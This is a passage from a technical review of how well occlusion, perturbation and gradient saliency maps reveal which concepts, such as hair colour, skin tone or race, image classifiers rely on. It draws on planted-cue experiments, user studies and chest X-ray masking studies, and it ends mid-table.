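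Replacing the grey with generated content helps only if the generator produces hair of another colour, and a generator that matches the rest of the picture will tend to produce blonde hair. A search that changes named attributes, such as CEM-MAF, can tell A and B apart, because recolouring the hair changes B's label but not A's.

The example proves only that a map does not determine a concept's effect. Real networks aren't arbitrary functions, and a map that highlights the hair is still a good reason to test the hair before the wall behind it.

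*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same ambiguity in a network trained to estimate age. Its maps mark the eye region in three faces, which the network placed in the age groups 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and over 60. The researchers examined the network's internal units and attributed the first prediction to large irises and round eyes, the second to more visible eye-white and more apparent eyebrows, and the third largely to wrinkles and tear sacs. They made the maps by tracing the score back through the network, without covering any part of the image, so the ambiguity isn't limited to methods that use masks.

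Maps of heart tracings have the same weakness. *Signal or noise?* points out that when a map highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat, the model may have used the bump's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it.

### A cue spread over the whole picture

The hair at least had a location. For a property with none, take a classifier that responds only to average brightness. Its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, is

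$$z = 10 \times (\text{mean brightness} - 0.5),$$

and it gives the label whenever $z$ is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To keep the sums easy, suppose that every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture has brightness 0.6, and that 40 percent of the pixels belong to a face.

| Change | Mean brightness | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| One 32-by-32 patch set to grey, 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.98 |
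| Whole face set to grey, 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.60 |
| Whole picture set to grey, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| Face darkened to 0.3 | 0.480 | −0.20 |

Darkening the face flips the classifier's label, but the occlusion map does not show this effect. The occlusion map is flat because the patch lowers the logit by 0.02 wherever it is placed, whether on the wall or on a cheek. LIME and RISE also produce flat maps.

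The searches for smallest regions do worse. If one original pixel remains and the rest of the image is grey, the mean is still just above 0.5, so any single pixel counts as a sufficient region. The label changes only when grey replaces the whole picture.

These results are correct. Every region does contribute equally, and a reader would be wrong only to conclude that nothing about the face can matter much. The reader can even calculate the right answer from the map if the patch has the right shade. A patch of brightness 0.3 lowers the logit by about 0.061, and multiplying this by 19.6, the area of the face in patches, gives the full drop of 1.2. This works because the patch imitates darker skin and because the contributions are additive. In a deep network they generally aren't additive, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017)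 notes that the number of features removed together strongly influences the result of an occlusion test.

A smallest-change search still works in this example if it can alter the whole picture. With the usual squared distance, the smallest change that flips the label darkens every pixel by slightly more than 0.1, and a viewer would see a dimmer photograph. A search that may alter only 10 percent of the picture, the limit MaskDiME uses for age, can't flip the label, because even turning those pixels completely black leaves the logit at 0.40.

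Even the unrestricted search darkens the wall as much as the skin, so the auditor learns that brightness matters and must then realise that skin tone affects brightness.

### Either of two cues

Suppose a classifier's score for "female" is the larger of two numbers, one for lipstick and one for long hair. Each number is 0.9 if the cue is visible and 0 if it isn't. If a face has both cues, covering only the lips or only the hair leaves the score at 0.9.

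| Method | Result for lipstick | Result for long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, with equal weights for all combinations | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Smallest sufficient region | Only one of the two, whichever is smaller | Only one of the two, whichever is smaller |
| Smallest destroying region | Included | Included |

As with the pair of eyes, the occlusion map misses both cues, while methods that hide several regions at once find them. RISE gives each cue an average score of 0.90 and an irrelevant region 0.675. The smallest sufficient region contains only one of the two cues.

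Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this saturation. In their example, the output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output. The gradient is also zero, so using it is no better than covering an input. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes saturation as widespread among image classifiers, because many visual features can support one label.

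Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used a trained network to generate two patches on a background of noise, tuned so that either patch alone produced the same output as both. They then measured whether the importance a method gave one patch rose and fell with the importance it gave the other. Extremal perturbation, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's search for the smallest sufficient region, had the lowest correlation of the nine methods (−0.68), because it tended to pick one patch and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, had the highest (0.70), but it also gave a lot of importance to patches that had no effect on the output, so its high correlation is not a strong reason to prefer it. Extremal perturbation gave such patches the least importance of all nine methods.

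For the face with lipstick and long hair, zero is the correct effect of removing the lipstick alone. The average effect over many faces depends on the share $q$ that have long hair. For the same classifier, it is $0.9(1-q)$, or 0.09 when nine in ten do and 0.63 when three in ten do. An edit that changed a person's apparent gender might alter both cues together and lower the score by 0.9. We can't use a map of one face to choose between these numbers, because they measure the effects of different changes on different groups of people.

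### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the picture and its output for a reference, such as a blank picture. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two classifiers equal the sum of its scores for each. Both conditions hold for SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the picture.

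They showed that such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the classifier behaves near the picture, such as whether the output depends on a certain feature at all or whether increasing the feature would raise the output. This means that, in the worst case, any rule for reading the scores raises false alarms at least as often as it detects the behaviour. The result requires a moderately rich class of possible classifiers, which neural networks easily provide.

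A feature can have the same importance in two classifiers even though changing it affects their scores in opposite ways. Suppose each classifier's raw score depends only on brightness, which is 0 in the reference and 1 in the picture. The first classifier's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as brightness increases. The second's rises from 0 to 1.5 at brightness 0.75, then falls to 1 at brightness 1. A complete method must give brightness an importance of 1 in both cases, because importances must add up to the difference in score between the picture and the reference. But darkening the picture slightly lowers the first score and raises the second.

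The theorems apply to groups of features as well as single ones. They don't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture) or LIME. They also don't cover occlusion maps, because the drops in those maps need not add up to the total, as in the example of the two cues. Bilodeau and colleagues list mask-based methods among those that still lack a theory of this kind.

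The theorems also concern how a classifier responds to its inputs, such as pixels, rather than to gender or race. They describe the worst case over a class of classifiers, so they don't show that SHAP misleads about any particular network. In the researchers' experiments on images, though, the attribution methods performed close to random guessing, which is some evidence that the worst case matters in practice.

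Their positive result matters just as much for perturbation. Running the classifier repeatedly can answer a precisely stated question if the inputs are chosen for that question. Altering images is therefore a sound approach, but a question about skin tone requires altering skin tone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that, because every method that divides a score among features builds in assumptions about references, perturbations or similar choices, a heatmap should come with a statement of those assumptions.

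### Concepts that can be covered

Some concepts do occupy a specific region of an image. Fong and Vedaldi could compare eyes with feet because annotators could mark both. Annotators can also mark hats, necklaces and glasses.

Covering an object can give the exact effect of the concept when the background behind the object is known. Goyal, Feder and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and position. Taking the object out restores the original photograph, so removing its pixels is the same as removing the concept. The object's effect on the score for "bathroom" was 0.69 when 99 percent of the bathroom pictures and 1 percent of the shower pictures contained it. Comparing pictures with and without the object gave 0.84 instead.

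The effect of glasses on a real face is harder to measure, because nobody has a photograph of what lies behind the frames. Suppose a face with glasses scores 0.80 for "female". A grey bar over the glasses lowers the score to 0.50, but it also hides the eyes. An edited version with no glasses and both eyes visible scores 0.78. The bar suggests an effect of 0.30, when the true effect for this face is 0.02. Painting realistic eyes into the gap solves the problem, but the method then edits a named attribute instead of covering pixels. Goyal, Feder and colleagues took this approach to glasses. A mask also cannot add glasses to a face that lacks them.

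Covering the relevant pixels works fully for pasted objects and is often a reasonable first test for a necklace or an ink mark, but it doesn't extend to age or skin tone. Covering lipstick tests the contribution of lipstick, which may be only a small part of how the classifier responds to gender.

### Averaging maps over many pictures

A second reply is that even if a map of one face is ambiguous, thousands of maps together may not be. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) added up saliency over outlines that mark what each part of a picture shows, and used the totals to measure how much artefacts such as ink influence a classifier of skin lesions. The method suits ink well because ink has an outline.

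*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that the share of a heatmap inside an annotated region measures spatial agreement, not how much the output depends on that region. For example, a classifier can use evidence inside and outside an annotated lesion even when its heatmap lies mostly inside.

Faces must be aligned before their maps can be averaged. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, 2021) fits a three-dimensional model to each face, covers one small patch at a time, and records each drop in the network's score at the matching point on a standard frontal face. Once the average included 1,000 faces, adding more barely changed it. For a network that classified gender, the average map highlighted the corners of the eyes, which was not obvious from individual maps. For age, it highlighted many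 parts of the face. Balasubramanian also co-wrote the paper by Dash and colleagues, so the criticism of occlusion comes partly from someone who has developed the method.

*FaceX* (2024) averages over named regions of the face and also displays the patches with the most impact. One test used a gender classifier trained on data in which being female and having blond hair went together 99 percent of the time. Hair and eyebrows were among the most important regions, and the importance of hair fell sharply after training designed to reduce the bias, so averaged maps can evidently track such a change. But the region was labelled "hair", not "hair colour", and the researchers knew that colour was the problem because they had arranged the data that way.

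Grouping the maps by an attribute can separate two classifiers that a single photograph couldn't. On dark-haired women, classifier A's maps would mark the hair and classifier B's would not. But the variation in hair colour comes from the dataset, so anything else that differs between blonde and dark-haired women could confound the comparison. For the brightness classifier, neither averaging nor grouping makes the face stand out, because the average of many flat maps is flat.

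### Leaving the meaning to a person

Someone who knows the data may guess what a marked region means. John and colleagues had expected their gender network to use the mouth, jaw and cheeks, but the averaged map marked the corners of the eyes. They suspected eye makeup was the reason, because the network had learned from photographs of celebrities.

The researchers then collected a few pictures of people with and without eye makeup and ran the network on them. Makeup lowered the score for "male" in every man they tried, sometimes enough to change the label. The absence of makeup lowered the score for "female" by a smaller amount. The map led the researchers to this fault, but the evidence that makeup was responsible came from the second test, which changed the makeup itself. A few pictures from the internet can't show how large the effect is in general. The map for age gave no similar starting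 point because it marked cues all over the face.

Seeing a map may also make people less likely to guess the right concept. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned features such as legs, tail and outline more often than those who didn't, and mentioned colour and background less often. The study's explanation is that a general property such as colour has no particular pixels for a map to highlight. Someone looking at a map from classifier B might therefore name the hair and never consider that it is blonde.

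## Tests with planted cues and with human users

John and colleagues had to find new photographs to check their guess about eye makeup, because nobody has a list of the cues that a network trained on ordinary pictures uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that the cues people most want a map to reveal are the ones nobody knows about. Human judgement can't replace a list of these cues. If a network recognises a bird by a watermark in the corner, a map that marks the bird's wing is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

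Researchers can test explanations by planting a spurious cue in the training data. They might add a hospital's tag to all the training X-rays of one class, train a network, confirm that it relies on the tag, and then check whether an explanation reveals this.

### Forcing a classifier to use a cue

Adding a cue to one class doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, since the network may rely on other differences between the classes. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test with dogs and birds on different backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures was accurate when shown either the animal alone or the background alone, so it was unclear which one a correct map should mark.

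Their solution is to make the original labels less informative. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A classifier that ignores the planted cue then can't expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the labels are random, so $p^*$, the best expected accuracy without the cue, is 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues then add the cue to every picture whose new label is "positive". A network that reaches 95 percent accuracy must rely almost entirely on the cue, so a correct map should assign nearly all the importance to the altered part of the picture.

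They trained 100 networks this way on photographs of similar-looking birds. The cue was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue, each confined to part of the picture. Seventy networks scored above 95 percent. The five map methods included LIME, a true perturbation method. None reliably gave the altered region nearly all the importance. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69 percent of the importance to regions that covered 40 percent of the picture, compared with the 40 percent a random map would have given them.

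The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative label. A mask can cover a watermark but can't add a missing one, just as it can't add glasses to a face.

### Cues that users know about and cues they don't

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained small six-layer networks and larger ResNet-50 networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class of training pictures. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures from other classes changed the network's prediction to the class with the planted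 cue for more than 85 percent of them, and as normal if this happened for less than 10 percent.

The answer key for each picture marked only the cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared it with the maps using a similarity index, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance and 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one. These are the averages for hand X-rays:

| Cue in the picture | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
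|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, and the network relies on it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, and the network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, and the network relies on it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when it did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of reliance. They mostly failed to highlight the blur, which was in the background but had no object or outline for a map to pick out. The blur result is less certain than the tag result because an appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

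The four methods in the study all use gradients. It didn't test occlusion maps, LIME or RISE. An occlusion map might well give fewer false alarms, since covering a tag that the network ignores should barely change the score. Blur would probably still be hard to detect, because covering one part of the background with a square leaves the rest blurred.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. On such pictures, three of the four methods produced maps that only weakly resembled a normal network's maps, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. A user with one network has no normal copy to compare it with, so they couldn't see this difference, and it wouldn't point to a tag that isn't in the picture. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a measure that works across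 all types of explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some participants learned in advance that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The median answers for classifiers that did rely on one were:

| Explanation shown | Participants told about possible cues | Participants not told |
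|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 2 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

TCAV measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. It was the only explanation that led people to reject the classifier, and only when they knew about possible cues. The other explanations had some use, because even participants who hadn't been warned about cues became more doubtful than those who saw no explanation. But the influential training pictures also got a median of 3 for normal classifiers, so some of that doubt had little to do with the cue.

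### Newer tests with watermarks, brightness and colour

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the false alarms more thoroughly. They put a translucent watermark on 80 percent of dog pictures and 20 percent of cat pictures for one group of networks, on half of each for another group, and on no pictures for the rest. The watermark was a useful sign of a dog only for the 80/20 group. When it stopped predicting the label, those networks' performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

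The maps hardly reflected this difference. Five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was visible, whichever group the network came from. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that importance. In a comparison of the 80/20 and half-and-half groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

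Clark and colleagues also planted a cue that covered the whole picture by darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. The networks relied on it heavily, and their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer helped predict the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained.

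These results cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, in which a map of a horse photograph showed that a network relied on a photographer's watermark. The map might have marked the watermark even if the network hadn't relied on it. But Clark and colleagues tested only methods that work backwards through the network or use its gradients, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to occlusion maps, which are made by rerunning the classifier on altered pictures.

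In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted three cues in pictures of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, and a colour cast over the whole picture. They then used outlines of the clothing to discourage networks from using the cues. Training on the clothing alone worked best for the square and for strongly matched backgrounds. It helped less with the colour cast, which covers the clothing too, so no mask can separate them.

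They also trained networks to produce maps that highlighted the clothing. This raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the cue's help by at most 1.6 points. A map can therefore move to the right place while the network still uses much the same evidence.

Some newer methods look for unknown cues without a pixel map. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) ranks concepts inside a network by how they interact with its mistakes. This requires ordinary class labels but no labels for the cue.

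### Deletion and insertion scores

Many comparisons of explanation methods use the deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE and which need no planted cue. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from most to least important and plots the classifier's output as it falls. For the insertion score, it adds the pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred picture. A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

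A map can do as well as possible on both and still not identify the concept. Of the two hypothetical classifiers that count cells of hair, one responds to hair of any colour and the other only to blonde hair. If the woman's blonde hair fills 100 of the picture's 400 cells, each classifier's score falls from 0.90 to 0.10 as the hair disappears.

| Order of the cells | Deletion area | Insertion area |
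|---|---|---|
| Hair first | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No order scores better than putting the hair first, and both classifiers produce these same scores. The scores confirm that the hair matters, but not whether its length or its colour does. When the classifier that responds to average brightness is given an evenly bright picture, every order produces the same curve, so a careful map scores the same as a random one.

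The two scores can also disagree about which method is best. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.34 for LIME. On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.044 and LIME 0.051, but a method that traces the score back through the network reached 0.014. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that the rankings still usually disagree, and attributes this partly to altered pictures that differ from the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement value heavily affects the rankings, so missingness bias affects the test as well as the maps.

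Researchers have begun to optimise maps for these scores directly, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which makes the scores less useful as an independent check. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps for insertion scores to examine what happens inside the network. It points out that a high insertion score shows only that the visible pixels are enough to drive the output along one sequence of altered pictures, and does not constrain how the network computes that output.

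### Removing pixels and retraining

Missingness bias alone can make the output fall in a deletion test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid this:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels with an uninformative value.
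3. Train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares.

If accuracy drops quickly, the removed pixels carried information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining pixels. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each step to allow for chance. They checked the procedure on artificial data by removing the informative features last, and accuracy stayed level until removal reached those features at 75 percent.

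*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran this test on CIFAR-10. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, removing the 70 percent of pixels that the maps ranked highest didn't reduce accuracy. Extremal perturbations, a true perturbation method, were among the best. Part of their advantage probably came from the smoothness of their maps, since smoothing the maps of a slightly weaker method made it perform as well. Smooth maps remove pixels in blobs, which are harder to guess from the surrounding pixels than isolated pixels are.

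Retraining has its own problem, because the new network can learn to use different features. Suppose a classifier recognises women by lipstick, and a map correctly marks the lips. If the lips are removed from every picture, a new network can learn to use long hair and be just as accurate. The test would then reject a correct map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are removed, and Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism. The test measures how much information about the label the marked pixels add to the rest of the picture, which can differ from how much the original classifier relied on them.

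### Whether maps help people

An accurate map doesn't help an auditor much if they can't predict from it what the classifier will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people make such predictions, with 1,150 participants in three scenarios. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants in training saw pictures with the classifier's predictions, and some also saw explanations. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out visually, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This control separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of having one's attention drawn to part of a picture.

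In one scenario, the classifier had learned a biased way of telling huskies from wolves. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The maps helped much more in some scenarios than in others, so success at exposing one bias doesn't reliably predict success with another. This finding is about attribution methods in general, not specifically those that cover regions of the image.

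Two older results suggest that maps are no better at warning people about mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues note that the 2020 study in which saliency maps drew people's attention away from colour also found that the maps gave limited help in predicting a network's output on new pictures. *HIVE* (2021) tested explanations on nearly 1,000 people and found that they encouraged trust even when the prediction was wrong, and that participants couldn't use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *HIVE* tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to produce their own explanations, but no perturbation method. The bird-teaching and CEM-MAF studies tested perturbation methods, but didn't test whether people could catch errors.

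### Comparisons with radiologists

Medical scans allow a different kind of test, because radiologists can mark the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, of seven saliency methods, including occlusion. The researchers compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays, and had a separate group of radiologists mark the same images. All seven methods matched the outlines significantly less well than the second group did. Even Grad-CAM, generally the best method, had an average overlap 24 percent lower than that group's.

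The classifier was very good at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, yet the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. This gap doesn't show whether the map was wrong or correctly showed that the classifier was using something other than the device.

Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, studied how experts interpret true occlusion maps. They covered small cubes of three-dimensional lung scans one at a time, which takes 32,768 model runs per scan at the resolution they describe. They showed 36 radiologists the maps for 20 patients and asked them to describe the important areas.

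The radiologists agreed on a basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", in only 5 of 41 areas. The maps also didn't help them recognise the classifier's false alarms. In the three harmless areas that it had mistaken for cancer, most radiologists saw a nodule, and they used some terms associated with cancer more often than for the harmless areas it had judged correctly. No group worked without the maps, so the study can't show whether the maps improved or worsened the radiologists' judgements. It does show that even specialists can name different things in the same marked area.

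Evidence of practical benefit is still scarce. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found none that measured how explanations affected the people reading the scans or their workflow.

### Planting a dependence on gender or age

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used personal characteristics as planted cues instead of watermarks. They built 130 object detectors with known biases, including an apron detector that gives a full score only when a woman wears the apron and a glasses detector that gives higher scores to older wearers. Each combines an ordinary detector with a second program that lowers the score if the chosen attribute is missing.

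An AI agent then tried to find each bias. It proposed an explanation in words, generated or edited pictures to test it, and revised the explanation if the scores didn't match. Its descriptions predicted the detectors' responses better than descriptions from three simpler automated methods did. It did worse on biases that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men, perhaps because of biases in the language model behind the agent. In a separate test of detectors that responded to either of two attributes, it found both in only 20 percent of cases.

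This is good evidence that changing attributes can reveal a dependence on gender or age, but Li and colleagues didn't compare their agent with saliency maps. The biases they tested were also simpler than those a network learns from photographs, because a separate program decided whether the person was a woman. The studies that tested saliency maps planted tags, blur, colour and brightness. The maps' failures in those studies make it likely that they would also miss or misrepresent skin tone, but the studies didn't measure how often this happens.

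A direct test for skin tone would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could randomly label face photographs, darken the skin in every photograph labeled positive, train a classifier and make occlusion maps. Maps that marked the skin would score well on Zhou and colleagues' measure, but an auditor might still read the marked cheeks as wrinkles or makeup, so the test would also need people to name the property. Gender would be harder to plant, because changing a person's apparent gender can alter the hair, brows, jaw and skin together, leaving no single region to check the maps against.

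## Masking studies of race in medical scans and gender in photographs

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although radiologists know of no feature on the scan that reliably indicates it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tried to find where in the scans this information lies, partly by covering, cropping and degrading them.

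### Race in chest X-rays

The researchers' three main collections contain about 680,000 chest X-rays from more than 200,000 patients. Patients reported their own race, which the researchers treat as a social, political and legal category, not a measure of ancestry. They compared Asian, Black and White patients. They left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded that group inconsistently, and other groups because they were too small.

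They measured success with the AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If a network scores X-rays for "Black", the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient's X-ray scores higher than that of a randomly chosen patient who isn't Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The networks achieved AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 per patient for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Gichoya and colleagues relied on a common belief among radiologists that people can hardly identify race from scans. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested that belief by asking three experienced radiologists to judge race, sex and age from 480 chest X-rays. It concludes that a general-purpose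 imaging model encodes such information beyond human levels.

None of the obvious explanations accounted for the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest pixels, where bone appears on an X-ray, to hide differences in bone density still left an AUC of about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the labels suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few scans to learn from.

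### Covering parts of the X-ray

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the masking experiments in more detail. In some experiments the researchers trained a new network on the altered scans, and in others they showed altered scans to a network trained only on complete ones. These two designs test different things. The figures below are for MIMIC-CXR, one of the public collections, and those for single cells are only for distinguishing White patients from everyone else.

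| What the network saw | Trained on altered scans? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The whole scan | | 0.93–0.94 |
| The scan with one cell of a 3 × 3 grid blacked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| One cell from the top row, enlarged | Yes | 0.87–0.88 |
| One cell from the middle row, enlarged | Yes | 0.81–0.82 |
| One cell from the bottom row, enlarged | Yes | 0.60–0.75 |
| Everything except the lungs | No | 0.85–0.87 |
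| Only the lungs | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| The scan with the region marked by a saliency map covered | No | 0.67 or more |

The retrained networks show that information about race is widespread and redundant. Whichever cell is missing, a network can learn to predict race almost as well from the other eight. Gichoya and colleagues add that a single cell was in most cases enough for almost the same performance as the whole scan. That seems overstated, since it roughly fits the top row but not the other two rows.

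As with the ROAR test, retraining can't show which parts of the scan the original network relied on. The last three rows concern a network trained on complete scans, but missingness bias may explain part of its drops in performance. The performance that remains after masking is more informative. The researchers used Grad-CAM to mark the regions that seemed to matter most and covered them with a rectangle. The network could still identify race much better than chance, so it must have been able to use other parts of the scan. A small caveat is that the rectangle's size and position depended on each scan's map, and could themselves have carried some information about race.

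The researchers also examined the saliency maps with radiologists, but nobody found an anatomical structure that the maps consistently marked.

### Testing the maps themselves

Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, applied eight saliency methods to a network that identifies race from chest X-rays. They tested whether the network could identify race from the region each method marked when shown that region alone, and whether removing the region misled the network. When the region covered 30 percent of the scan, only RISE, which averages the scores over many random masks, passed both tests.

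This is consistent with the findings of Gichoya and colleagues. A region of one scan can matter a great deal to one network even if no region matters consistently across scans and a new network could predict race without it. RISE also had an advantage, because it ranks regions by hiding parts of the picture and the tests hide parts of the picture too.

Passing both tests still doesn't show what in the region indicates race. Konate and colleagues advise caution with such maps because there is no known correct answer to compare them with, and because the network may sometimes use low-level features of the image. A radiologist who looks for an organ inside the marked region may miss those features.

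### Filters, tiny pictures and grey levels

A filter removes one kind of detail from the whole picture, while covering a region removes everything in that region. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns, which leaves a blurred picture, and a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, which leaves mostly edges and texture.

Gichoya and colleagues trained new networks on filtered scans. Performance stayed high under low-pass filtering until the scans were severely blurred, and under high-pass filtering even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Performance also fell only gradually as the scans were shrunk. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and, in the earlier version of the study, still 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4.

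Such a small number of pixels can't show much anatomy, so overall brightness might partly reveal a patient's race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested this on 298,827 X-rays. For each scan, they calculated the share of pixels at each of 255 grey levels and gave a model only those shares, which would stay the same if the pixels were shuffled.

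The best model distinguished Black patients from White patients with an AUC of 0.70. Burns and colleagues report an AUC of 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else, but this is well above the other AUCs in the same table, and the accuracy beside it is unusually low, so the two figures may have been swapped. Either way, the counts carry some information about race but far less than the complete scans. An occlusion map would have difficulty revealing this cue, as with the classifier that responded only to average brightness.

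### Scanner settings

Grey levels depend on the machine as well as the body. The voltage of the X-ray tube, the exposure and the position of the patient all affect how a scan looks. If hospitals image one racial group more often at the bedside, for example, a network could identify race partly from signs of a bedside X-ray.

Gichoya and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their networks worked on scans from other hospitals, and training on scans from a single type of machine or a single hospital location made little difference. Burns and colleagues restricted the data further, to one scanner model and a narrow range of voltage and exposure. With these controls, a small network given only the grey-level counts did worse than chance at separating Black patients from everyone else, but a network given the complete scans still reached 0.99.

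Later work gives the settings a larger role. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) as finding that technical factors such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition. The full title of Lotter's paper adds that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups.

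These findings are compatible if the scanner settings and the body carry redundant information about race. A network that can't use the settings may use the body instead, so a high score under strict controls doesn't rule out that the network used the settings when they were available.

### A signal outside the heart

Cropping heart scans narrowed the location down much further. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied why programs that outline the heart's chambers work better for some races than for others. They used magnetic resonance images from 218 Black and 218 White participants, matched by age and sex, in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

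They trained a new classifier for each version of the images:

| Version | Accuracy in identifying race |
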